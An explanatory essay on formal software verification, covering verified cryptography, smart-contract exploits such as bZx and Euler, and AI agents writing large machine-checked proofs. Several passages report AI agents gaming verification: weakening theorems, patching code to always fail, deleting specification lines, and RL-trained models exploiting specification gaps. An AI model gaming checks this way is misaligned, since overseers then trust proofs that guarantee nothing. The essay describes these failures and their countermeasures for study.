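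While Fiat-Crypto covers only the arithmetic, the HACL* library covers whole algorithms. Its developers wrote and verified them in a C-like language, then translated them into C. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) lists Firefox, Python and WireGuard, the VPN software built into Linux, among HACL*'s users. A related library, EverCrypt, combines verified C and assembly and chooses the best version for each processor, but companies that adopted it commonly kept their own unverified code to do this. According to Ho and colleagues, product engineers distrust generated code because they may have to maintain it.

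### Proofs about companies' own code

More recently, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have proved properties of code that their own engineers wrote. The need to replace elliptic-curve cryptography gave them a good occasion to start. A large quantum computer could break it, and attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Companies had to write new code for both, with little experience of where the mistakes would be.

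Overflow was an obvious danger. ML-KEM works with remainders after division by 3,329, and programs usually store them in 16-bit integers, which hold values up to 32,767. Amazon explains that computing the remainder after every operation would be too slow, so fast programs wait until a value might overflow. If a program adds ten remainders before doing this, the total can reach 33,280, which doesn't fit. But the sum of ten random remainders overflows only about once in 400 trillion attempts, so random testing will almost certainly miss the bug.

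In Amazon's ML-KEM code, every C function has a contract that limits the size of its inputs and outputs. CBMC, a model checker for C, checks each function against its contract and assumes that the functions it calls meet theirs. If a programmer loosens one function's limits, the check fails for any function that relied on the tighter ones. Amazon Web Services (2026) lists 191 such proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA. For the C code, the proofs mostly show that there is no overflow or invalid memory access, which is close to the Silver level described earlier.

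The slowest parts are written in assembly, and Amazon uses the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that their results are mathematically correct. The new ML-KEM code runs 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast as the reference version it replaced. Outside Amazon, libOQS, an open-source library of quantum-resistant algorithms, uses the code by default, as Kostic (2026) reports in *AWS-LC Deploying Formally Verified PQ Crypto at Scale*.

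Amazon's proofs about assembly code grew out of s2n-bignum, its library for arithmetic on large numbers. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) count 615 routines in the library and 860,000 lines of proof. The proofs are about the bytes that the processor runs, so they depend on a handwritten model of the processor but not on a compiler. Amazon tests the model by running random instructions on both it and real chips. If an optimized routine is too complicated to verify directly, the engineers can verify a simpler one and prove that the two give the same results. Writing the code for two Curve25519 algorithms, verifying it this way and integrating it took one person-year, an effort that Amazon Web Services (2024) called "worth it at scale".

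Apple published its proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in May 2026. They cover code in corecrypto, a library that runs on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple's engineers connected the standard to the code in several steps:

- They translated the C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and a tool called SAW checked that the translation matched the code.
- Another tool translated the Cryptol version into Isabelle.
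- The engineers translated the NIST standards into Isabelle by hand and proved the two equivalent, in more than 50,000 proof steps.
- For each routine in Arm assembly, they proved that it gives the same result as the verified C routine it replaces.

The work revealed that an early version of ML-DSA was missing a step. In rare cases this would have produced wrong output, and the existing tests would not have caught it. The work also revealed an error in a third-party proof, which the engineers repaired for the values their code uses. The proofs assume that the C compiler is correct. SAW could not handle every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple tested that part instead.

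Microsoft is gradually rewriting SymCrypt, Windows' main cryptographic library, in Rust. Rust strictly limits which parts of a program can change a piece of data. A tool called Aeneas uses these limits to translate a function that changes an array into a mathematical function that returns a new array. People and AI agents can then reason about the mathematical function in Lean without tracking pointers, a task that accounted for much of the work on seL4.

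By September 2026, Ho and colleagues had verified 16,680 lines of Rust, some of it experimental code that is not part of SymCrypt. AI agents wrote most of the proofs. Their figures for four of the algorithms show how little of the result people have to trust:

| Algorithm | Lines of specification | Lines of Rust | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
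| AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 21,815 |
| ML-DSA | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |

People still have to compare the specification with the standard and check that the main theorems are strong enough, since the agents sometimes tried to weaken them, but Lean checks the rest.

One of the agents' proofs shows that a loop in ML-KEM always ends. The loop fills an array by reading 12-bit numbers from a generator and discarding any that are 3,329 or larger, so it would run forever if the generator stopped producing smaller numbers. The generator has finitely many internal states, and its update rule never takes two different states to the same next state, so it must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains a run of zeros, which the loop can use. The argument comes from the cryptographers Barbosa and Schwabe, and an agent turned it into a 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

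Ho and colleagues took about six months to verify their first routine, which speeds up multiplication in ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could formalize, write and verify a whole additional algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. They estimate that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust. That estimate leaves out the years of work on the tools, so it isn't directly comparable with the $362 per line for seL4.

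The proofs also revealed a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which returned some wrong bytes when a program read the output in pieces of certain lengths. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the code's output with another implementation's, so good testing was enough to find it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that test versions of Windows already use the verified ML-KEM and SHA-3 code.

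A library can be called verified even if parts of it have no proof. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux, a verified library that Firefox and Signal use, and in a companion library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification.

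### Leaking a secret through time

A cryptographic routine can compute the right answer every time and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. Here are two ways to compare a secret key with a guess:

```
# version 1
for i in 0 .. n-1:
    if key[i] != guess[i]:  return "different"
return "equal"

# version 2
diff = 0
for i in 0 .. n-1:
    diff = diff | (key[i] ^ guess[i])
return "equal" if diff == 0 else "different"
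```

The first version stops at the first wrong byte, so it takes slightly longer when more bytes at the start of the guess are right. An attacker who can measure this can try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the slowest and move on to the next. A 16-byte key then takes at most 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. The second version always goes through the whole key. It compares bytes with ^, which gives 0 only if they are equal, and collects any differences in diff.

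Both versions return the same answer for every input, so a test that checks only the answers can't distinguish them. Programmers call the second version *constant-time*, which means that two runs with the same public data but different secrets must execute the same instructions and use the same memory addresses, in the same order. Mazzucato and colleagues prove that a program is constant-time by writing a formula that predicts this sequence of instructions and addresses from the public data alone. For version 2, the formula uses only n and the addresses of the two arrays. Version 1 has no such formula, because its sequence depends on where the first difference is.

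This kind of proof can take little extra work to add to a correctness proof. For a routine of 1,033 instructions, it lengthened the proof from 2,303 lines to 2,633. Every s2n-bignum function that Amazon's main cryptographic library uses now has such a proof, except one whose name ends in "VARIABLE_TIME". The proofs don't cover instructions that the processor starts to execute on a guess and then abandons, and some processors may take longer to execute the same instruction for some secrets than for others.

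Apple and Microsoft write their code in constant-time style but check for leaks by testing. A proof that the C or Rust source code is constant-time would not rule out leaks in the compiled program, because the compiler can introduce them.

Constant-time code is also easier to get wrong. In a Rust implementation of FrodoKEM, another quantum-resistant algorithm, the comparison worked on 16-bit numbers and avoided even the final "if". It subtracted 1 from diff, dropped the last 8 bits and returned the lowest 8 bits of what remained, where 255 meant "equal" and 0 meant "different". If diff is 0, the subtraction wraps around to a number whose bits are all 1s, and the function returns 255. But if diff is 65,535, the subtraction gives 65,534, and dropping 8 bits from that leaves 255 too. Two long arrays of unrelated 16-bit numbers will usually produce this diff, so the function would report them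 as equal. A test that only used valid messages would not reveal the bug. Ho and colleagues found it during verification, and the fix was to drop 16 bits instead of 8.

### Programs that hold money

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain such as Ethereum. It can hold money, anyone can read it and call its functions, and its developers often cannot change it quickly after release. Unlike cryptographers, these developers rarely start with a precise specification, but some rules apply to almost any contract of a given kind. For example, in a contract for a simple token, a kind of digital money, all account balances should always add up to the total supply.

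Suppose a contract transfers tokens like this:

```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    a = balance[from]
    b = balance[to]
    require a >= amount
    balance[from] = a - amount
    balance[to]   = b + amount
```

Certora, a company that sells verification for smart contracts, lets developers write the rule in a specification language. Its prover can't add up the balances one by one, because Ethereum has 2¹⁶⁰ possible addresses. The specification therefore defines an extra variable, sum, which exists only in the proof. Whenever the contract changes a balance, the prover adds the new value to sum and subtracts the old one. It then uses an SMT solver to check whether the rule is an invariant, meaning that no function can start with sum equal to the total supply and end with the two unequal.

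The solver finds a counterexample to the code above, in which "from" and "to" are the same account. If I have 100 tokens and send all of them to myself, the contract first sets my balance to 0 and then to 100 + 100 = 200. Reading the recipient's balance after subtracting the amount from the sender's fixes the bug.

In September 2020, an attacker used this bug to take about $8 million from the lending service bZx, which later recovered the money. Two security firms had audited the code. Auditors may read code without writing down any property for a tool to check, and it seems nobody had checked this property.

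Developers mostly buy such services before they launch a contract or change one that already holds money. Some verification companies also work on the software that contracts run on. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes the company's work on cryptographic code and code that helps keep the blockchain consistent, for a project funded by the Ethereum Foundation. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) explains that the company translates Rust into Lean, as Microsoft does, and uses AI systems to find the proofs.

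A thief can move tokens from one account to another without changing the total, so a correct total doesn't by itself protect anyone's money. In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, another lending service, although several firms, including Certora, had reviewed parts of its code. An update in 2022 had added a function that let users donate their deposits to the service's reserves. The attacker borrowed heavily, then donated so much of the deposit securing the loan that the account became insolvent. Using a second account, the attacker took over the debt and the remaining deposit at the discount Euler offered for clearing bad loans, then withdrew the profit.

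The missing rule was that a user's action must never make their own account insolvent. Euler's programmers knew this rule, because other functions ended by checking that the account was still solvent. But they had left the check out of the new function, and apparently nobody had stated the rule as an invariant that a tool would test against every function, including ones added later. The attacker eventually returned most of the money.

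## What have AI agents proved about existing software?

In autumn 2026, two AI companies published proofs about widely used software. The proofs were far longer than those of seL4 and CompCert. Anthropic, working with the verification company Theorem, proved that test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. Google DeepMind proved that part of the code behind the messaging app Signal protects its users' messages. Anthropic's project could cover many libraries because it reused existing tests as specifications, but the properties it proved were mostly modest. DeepMind's project covered a single library in much more depth, and experts had to review every specification.

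### Turning a test into a theorem

Programmers often look for errors by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on millions of random inputs to see whether it crashes. To fuzz a library, they write a *fuzz harness*, a small test program that feeds random bytes to the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects. A harness for a compression library might look like this:

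```
test(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    assert decompress(packed) == data
```

Fuzzing tries as many inputs as time allows. OSS-Verify, the method in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), proves that the test ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, of which there are more than 10¹⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. In the compression example, the theorem would also guarantee that every file that small is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed, because a failed assertion counts as a crash.

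As Lim, Tu and colleagues explain in *Pre-QED* (2026), the work on each harness has four steps:

- A compiler turns the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a small and simple set of instructions. It also inserts checks that stop the program if it reads outside an array or does something that C leaves undefined. Such errors might otherwise pass unnoticed.
- A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. Nobody writes any part of it by hand.
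- Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
- If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem covers every operating system response that the model allows. For example, Linux may refuse a request for memory, and a program that doesn't handle the refusal could crash.

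Anthropic and Theorem applied the method to 239 harnesses. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical proof has about 600,000 lines and covers a program of 18,000 instructions, which is about 33 lines per instruction. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the total in its title, and that total is about 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Comparing lengths overstates what the agents achieved, since they have little reason to keep a proof short and the seL4 theorem is much stronger. But people don't have to read the proofs, because the proof checker verifies them.

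The main expense is now computing. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. At ten tokens a line, the finished proofs would come to 1.8 billion tokens. Failed attempts would raise this total, and any repetitive parts that the agents generated with scripts would lower it. Lim and colleagues list token cost among the things the method still has to improve. Many libraries share underlying code, so agents could save work by proving facts about that code once and reusing them.

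### The bugs, and how not to fix them

Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several:

- a counter in a decompression routine that could fall below zero, after which the program might write outside its memory;
- an error in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory;
- a read outside the permitted range that depends on the order in which a program uses its file handles;
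- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files;
- a logical error that let someone get around a limit on downloads.

If a program with room for 3 more bytes subtracts 5, its unsigned 32-bit counter wraps around to 4,294,967,294, and the program behaves as if it had 4 gigabytes of free space. The image decoder shows how proof can cover inputs that fuzzing is likely to miss. Fuzzers mostly use short inputs because they can run far more of them, so they are unlikely to try a 64-megabyte file with just the right contents.

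An agent under pressure to finish a proof may also be tempted to cheat. If an image decoder crashes on some files, the easiest patch is this one:

```
decode(data):
    return error
```

This program never crashes, so the theorem is true, but the library no longer decodes anything. OSS-Verify therefore penalizes patches and rewards an agent for proving which inputs a patch affects. A good result would show that the old and new versions behave identically except on inputs that used to cause the crash. The system also logs every patch for an audit. These precautions are sensible, but the theorem doesn't cover them, so someone who relies on a patched library also has to trust the audit.

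The proof applies to the patched version, so a user with an older copy doesn't benefit until the maintainers accept the fix and the user installs it.

### Proofs about compiled programs

OSS-Verify analyzes the bytes that the processor runs, as do the last step of the seL4 proof and Amazon's work on assembly code. Its proofs therefore don't depend on trusting the compiler or any model of C. The same tools can also handle programs in other languages.

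But machine code lacks much of the structure that makes source code easier to reason about. The line "if used >= size, stop" might become:

```
ld    a1, 8(a0)       # load size from memory
ld    a2, 16(a0)      # load used from memory
bgeu  a2, a1, done    # if used >= size, jump to "done"
```

The variables `size` and `used` have names and declared types in the source code, but in the compiled program they are bytes at two addresses, so the proof has to show that no instruction elsewhere has overwritten them. Agents can do this kind of bookkeeping, which people find exhausting, for 600,000 lines.

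OSS-Verify keeps the task manageable by restricting the environment. Its programs run one thread at a time, and each is *statically linked*, meaning a single file contains all the library code it needs. Most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors, in programs that load shared copies when they start. A bug in a library's source code will often show up on every processor, so the RISC-V proofs are still good evidence about the versions people use. But the proofs can't rule out an error that a compiler introduces only on x86, or one that appears only when two threads run at once.

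The security company Zellic and its partner V12 have begun to extend such proofs to x86. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (October 2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. The project began in mid-September, uses Lean, and combines AI models with human guidance.

The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. Glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, adds to the difficulty because it does a lot of work before the user's program begins and chooses among several versions of common routines to suit the processor. One such routine, strcmp, compares two pieces of text. In musl, the simpler library that Anthropic and Theorem used, strcmp compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with four jumps. The glibc version that Zellic had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps,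 and uses special instructions that process many bytes at once.

Zellic's theorem guarantees that every run that gets past start-up ends in a specified way. The program may still crash during start-up, although the theorem limits what it can do before crashing. The proof also assumes a specific processor model, because glibc might use different routines on another. Leip presents the work as a research preview, and it covers far less software than OSS-Verify. Still, it suggests that RISC-V was a convenient place to start and that the method can work on other architectures.

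### A proof about one way of using a library

Lim and colleagues have a more basic objection to OSS-Verify that would apply on any processor. A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof doesn't cover the other ways programs use the library.

They illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. A program opens a *handle*, which keeps track of the data's size and the current position (pos). It then calls read as often as it likes and closes the handle. In simplified form, read works like this:

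```
read(h, buf, len):
    if h.pos >= h.size:  return 0          # nothing left
    if len > h.size:     len = h.size      # the bug is here
    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos, into buf
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

The fuzz harness reads only once:

```
test(data):
    h = open(data)
    if open succeeded:
        read(h, buf, 64)
        close(h)
```

On the first read, the position is 0, so all the data is unread. Limiting len to the total size is then correct, and OSS-Verify can prove that the harness never crashes.

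Suppose the data has 64 bytes and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The first read moves the position to 40 and leaves 24 bytes. The library doesn't shorten the second read, because 40 is less than the total size of 64. It copies bytes 40 to 79, but the data ends at byte 63. The program has therefore read 16 bytes of memory beyond the end of the data, which could contain a password. The faulty line should have limited len to h.size − h.pos.

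The program used the library correctly, because the library is meant to allow repeated reads. The proof was also correct, but calling the library "verified" would be a mistake.

The bug that depended on the order of file operations suggests that some harnesses are more complex than this and try more than one sequence. But Lim and colleagues looked at 29 libraries with published OSS-Verify proofs and found that, on average, the harness called only 22.1% of the functions that the library offers. The share was even lower for several well-known libraries.

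Their remedy is a *verification harness*, which uses the input bytes to decide what to call next:

```
test(data):
    h = none
    while at least 2 bytes of data are left:
        op, arg = next two bytes
        if op means OPEN:
            if h is open:  close(h)
            h = open(next arg bytes)
        if op means READ and h is open:
            read(h, buf, arg % 64)
        if op means CLOSE and h is open:
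            close(h)
            h = none
```

Some input makes this harness open 64 bytes of data and then read 40 bytes twice. The claim that the harness never crashes is therefore false, and trying to prove it would expose the bug. The "and h is open" conditions matter just as much. Without them, the harness would sometimes crash by reading from a closed handle, which would be the caller's fault, not the library's.

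Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write such harnesses. One agent reads the library's code and documentation to work out the rules for using it. Another writes the harness, and a third states the rules about order in *temporal logic*, a notation for claims such as "no read happens after a close until the next open". A final step checks that the harness obeys the rules. The agents produced 234 of these rules for the 29 libraries, and the new harnesses called 89.3% of the functions on average:

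| Library | Purpose | Functions called by fuzz harness | Functions called by verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| libpcap | Recording network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Varnish | Speeding up websites | 0.7% | 71.7% |

The percentages count every function that appears in a harness, regardless of how many call orders or arguments the harness tries. Ordinary fuzzing with the new harnesses also exposed new bugs.

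But Lim and colleagues go too far when they describe a proof about such a harness as a proof about every well-behaved program. Their example never requests more than 63 bytes at a time, because arg % 64 is at most 63, so it omits the one call that the old harness made, which requested 64. It also never opens more than 255 bytes of data and never has two handles open at once, although they count several open handles among the legal uses. These gaps are easy to fix once noticed, but they got into a harness of about 40 lines that Lim and colleagues had written to make this very point.

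Larger libraries would give agents and reviewers many more chances to miss something. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two major cryptographic libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions and people could not properly review a harness covering them all. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft, both veterans of the seL4 project, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

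### Why the better harness is harder to prove

The old harness makes a single sequence of calls that always starts with a freshly opened handle, so an agent can follow it from start to finish. The new harness allows any number of calls, so the agent needs an invariant that describes every state the library can reach.

For the small library, the main part of that invariant is h.pos ≤ h.size. The corrected read function preserves it, since it never copies more than h.size − h.pos bytes. The faulty version breaks it because two reads of 40 bytes move the position to 80 in data of size 64. The agent must also prove that whenever the harness treats a handle as open, the handle points to valid memory.

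The agent can then show, one function at a time, that a legal call doesn't crash and preserves the invariant, which covers sequences of legal calls of any length. In real libraries, such invariants also have to describe linked data structures and which part of the program may release each piece of memory. In a compiled program, these too appear only as bytes at addresses.

Invariants were also the most laborious part of the seL4 proof, so the fuzz harnesses may have spared Claude much of the hardest work. Lim and colleagues have published their 29 harnesses as a challenge for other teams' provers.

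Some software already has a better specification than its tests. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. In another experiment, it wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To check the description itself, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the exceptions were known special cases.

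### What Signal promises

DeepMind chose a program with more demanding requirements. The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages, and is supposed to limit the damage if someone steals a phone's secret keys.

Part of the protection comes from changing the key for every message. In simplified form, both phones hold a secret value called chain and repeat two steps:

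```
message_key = H(chain, 1)
chain       = H(chain, 2)
```

The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals the current value of chain can compute later keys but not earlier ones, so old messages stay secret. To protect future messages, the phones regularly mix in a new secret that the thief doesn't know. Signal's current version, the Triple Ratchet, adds secrets that should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

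If a programmer left out the second line on both phones, every message would use the same key. The phones could still decrypt each other's messages, so a test that only sent and received messages would pass. A proof about the protocol's design would not catch the error either, because the design is correct. DeepMind therefore wanted a proof about the compiled code.

### How DeepMind's agents proved it

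The system, called AlphaProof Code, divides the work among many AI agents. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describe the main stages. People set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different roles, such as writing specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. Agents then used Lean to formally model AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use, and how Linux runs a program. People and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into specifications, and human experts reviewed each specification.

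Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon then wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines cover the protocol's mathematics, and 5.3 million connect it to the compiled program, instruction by instruction. Finally, agents audited the result and marked about 1% of it for people to check. The whole project took four weeks.

The two parts add up to 6.5 million lines. The one-sentence summary attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) gives "over three million", which is true but misleadingly low. That figure matches neither part, so it may be left over from an earlier count. According to ETV Bharat, DeepMind's technical paper gives over six million.

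The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description that people have to trust, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out. This is 0.4% of the length of the proof, but three times the size of seL4's C code. An error in those lines could make the theorem weaker than it looks, or make it apply to a processor that doesn't exist. CompCert's model of the PowerPC contained errors of this kind.

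To test the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of Signal's code. Each time, the system proved that the altered version was insecure. A proof of insecurity is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, which might only mean that the agents gave up too early. The results also show that the specifications were not so weak that any program could meet them. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

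DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it verified. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, it has not disclosed the cost, and its researchers acknowledge that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work sped up their own. The four weeks therefore don't include all the work behind this result.

### What the Signal proof leaves out

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the theorem applies to a small program that sets up one-to-one conversations and exchanges messages. The theorem does not cover all of libsignal, the library that Signal's apps use, or the apps themselves. Lim's objection matters here too, because an app might call the library in a way that the small program never does.

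The proof also assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components meet their contracts, which state what each component should do. It can't detect a component that breaks its contract. The earlier bug in the libcrux library that caused decryption failures in Signal shows why this matters. Proofs of individual routines, such as those from Amazon and Microsoft, could replace some of these assumptions.

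Even if the code is perfect, any claim that a protocol keeps a secret depends on a model of the attacker. Cryptographers use two main kinds. A *symbolic* proof assumes that encryption is perfect. The attacker may intercept, reorder or invent messages, but can read an encrypted one only with its key. The proof shows that no sequence of these moves reveals the secret. A *computational* proof treats keys and messages as strings of bits, and the attacker as any program with a realistic amount of computing power. It shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that mathematicians believe is too hard for such a program.

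An attacker who guesses a 256-bit key at random has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right. A symbolic proof leaves out this possibility, while a computational proof includes it in an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success. Symbolic proofs are generally easier to automate, but computational proofs give more information about real attacks. Neither kind rules out an attacker reading messages from the phone's screen.

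### Cheaper proofs and changing code

A much cheaper proof about Signal came from a university team, whose AI tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500, according to Inc. Russia. A similar task had reportedly taken three people five months by hand. The saving is large, but if the proof was about the protocol's design, as the description suggests, the task was far smaller than DeepMind's.

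Another project, Signal Shot, aims to produce a machine-checked proof of Signal's messaging software. The Beneficial AI Foundation and the organization that develops Lean announced it in Paris in April 2026, according to Bhargavan's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026). The foundation is paying for the proof, and Runtime Verification intends to take part. The plan is to translate Signal's Rust source code into Lean with Aeneas, the tool that Microsoft uses for SymCrypt.

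Such a proof would rely on the translation and the Rust compiler being correct, which DeepMind's proof does not, but it should be easier to maintain. When programmers change one function, they can see which theorems mention it. A new version of the compiler can rearrange instructions throughout a program even if nobody has changed the source code, and agents would then have to repair or repeat a proof about the compiled version.

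## How reliably can AI agents write new programs with proofs?

OSS-Verify and AlphaProof Code proved properties of software that people had already written. An AI system that builds its own successor would have to write the new program as well. Reports about AI and verification often mix up three tasks:

- *Proving given code.* People supply a program and its specification, and the agent writes the proof.
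- *Writing code to a given specification.* People supply only the specification, and the agent writes both the program and the proof.
- *Writing the specification.* The agent turns what people want into a precise statement.

By autumn 2026, agents could almost always prove a short program correct when given its code. In the main published test of writing both code and proofs for whole repositories, the best agent finished 27 of 43. Writing specifications is harder to score, because no proof checker can check whether a specification describes what people want.

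### Write, check, repair

Agents produce verified programs by trial and error. Take this Dafny program, modelled on an example by Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, which adds up the first few odd numbers (1 + 3 + 5 and so on) and should return the square of how many there are:

```
method SumOdd(count: int) returns (total: int)
    requires count >= 0
    ensures total == count * count
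{
    total := 0;
    var k := 0;
    while k < count
    {
        total := total + 2 * k + 1;
        k := k + 1;
    }
}
```

The lines that start with "requires" and "ensures" are the specification. The program is correct, but Dafny rejects it. Without an invariant, all Dafny knows after the loop is that k is at least count, so it reports that it could not prove the "ensures" line. The agent reads this error and adds an invariant under the "while" line:

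```
        invariant total == k * k
```

Dafny can prove the invariant but still rejects the program, because the invariant doesn't rule out k having gone past count. The agent then adds a second invariant, 0 <= k <= count. Now k must equal count when the loop ends, so the first invariant matches the "ensures" line, and Dafny accepts the program. The process in Lean is similar, except that the agent mostly adds lemmas, smaller theorems that help prove the main one.

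AxDafny repeats this loop up to 20 times, each time giving the model its last attempt, the error messages and its notes on earlier attempts. Breen and colleagues tested it on 250 programming competition problems translated into Dafny specifications. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 produced a verified program for 11.6% of them. AxDafny succeeded on 56.4% overall but only 28% of the hard ones.

If a model produces a false proof, a correct checker will reject it, and the agent will only have wasted an attempt. But in July 2026, someone exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker to publish a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory (Openwall, 2026).

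The agent must also be unable to change what it has to prove. It could delete the "ensures" line, or write "assume false", after which Dafny will accept anything. AxDafny checks every attempt for such changes before running the verifier, and uses a second model to check for subtler ones.

A weak specification does more harm than an invented proof because it lets the checker accept useless programs, such as the earlier "binary search" that always returns −1. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny problems and rewarded them when the verifier accepted their programs. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. Tan then removed the problems that could be exploited this way and let the models retry after reading the verifier's errors. This time the score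 rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Proving given code

Verina is a collection of 189 short Lean programs with specifications. When it came out in 2025, the best model could prove only 4.9% of them in one attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, settled all 189, either by proving that the program meets its specification or by proving that it does not. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which proved all 189 using a small DeepSeek model for about $80, or 42 cents each.

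Agents also do well on many proofs from larger projects. In 2024, AutoVerus proved more than 90% of 150 small Rust programs correct using the Verus verifier. By the end of 2025, the best agent in the VeruSAGE study completed over 80% of 849 proofs from eight real Rust systems. For Lean, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents solved 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from existing repositories, though it did not test them on the full set of 500.

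Scores this high may depend as much on the tests as on the agents. Ganguly and colleagues generated new tasks by having an AI agent write Rust solutions to programming puzzles and then translating them into Lean. A proof about a translated program must also show that additions don't overflow and array accesses don't fail. With 30 minutes per task, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000. Some of the others may be impossible to prove, since an AI agent also wrote the specifications and could have made mistakes.

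Agents may change the code to make a proof easier. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes writing a decoder in Lean for the Zstandard compression format. Several language models could prove the subtle properties of its decoding table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. But they first had to rewrite some of the code that builds the table, because Lean's proof tools handled its style poorly.

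### Writing whole repositories

In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could write both code and proofs for software with many interacting parts. They translated 43 repositories into Lean, 30 of them from Python and the rest from verification languages. Together these have 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. An agent had 90 minutes per repository and got credit only if it proved every specification, because the code it had just written might violate any specification left unproved.

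| Agent | Repositories finished when writing code and proofs | When proving given code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code, at a cost of roughly $106 per finished repository. But there were 10 repositories that no agent finished in either version of the test. One of them covers the construction of the real numbers, and no agent proved any of its 82 specifications. The best agent also scored zero on a library for Unicode text and another for error-correcting codes when it had to write the code, but it proved more than half of each library's specifications when the code was supplied.

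The specifications that agents failed to prove often needed an invariant. One repository contains a smart contract that works like a piggy bank and has 23 specifications. In both versions of the test, every agent proved the same 17 and failed on the other six. Each of the 17 is about a single call to the contract. For example, one says that nobody can insert a negative amount. The other six cover every state the blockchain can reach, or every sequence of transactions. One of these requires the contract's recorded balance to match the money it holds. To prove this, an agent has to find an invariant that every possible transaction preserves.

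Agents that finished a repository usually proved general lemmas and used each one for several specifications. Others got stuck on problems they had created. In a library for polynomial arithmetic, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a small function instead of copying the definition from the specifications, and then tried in 16 separate files to prove that the two versions were equal.

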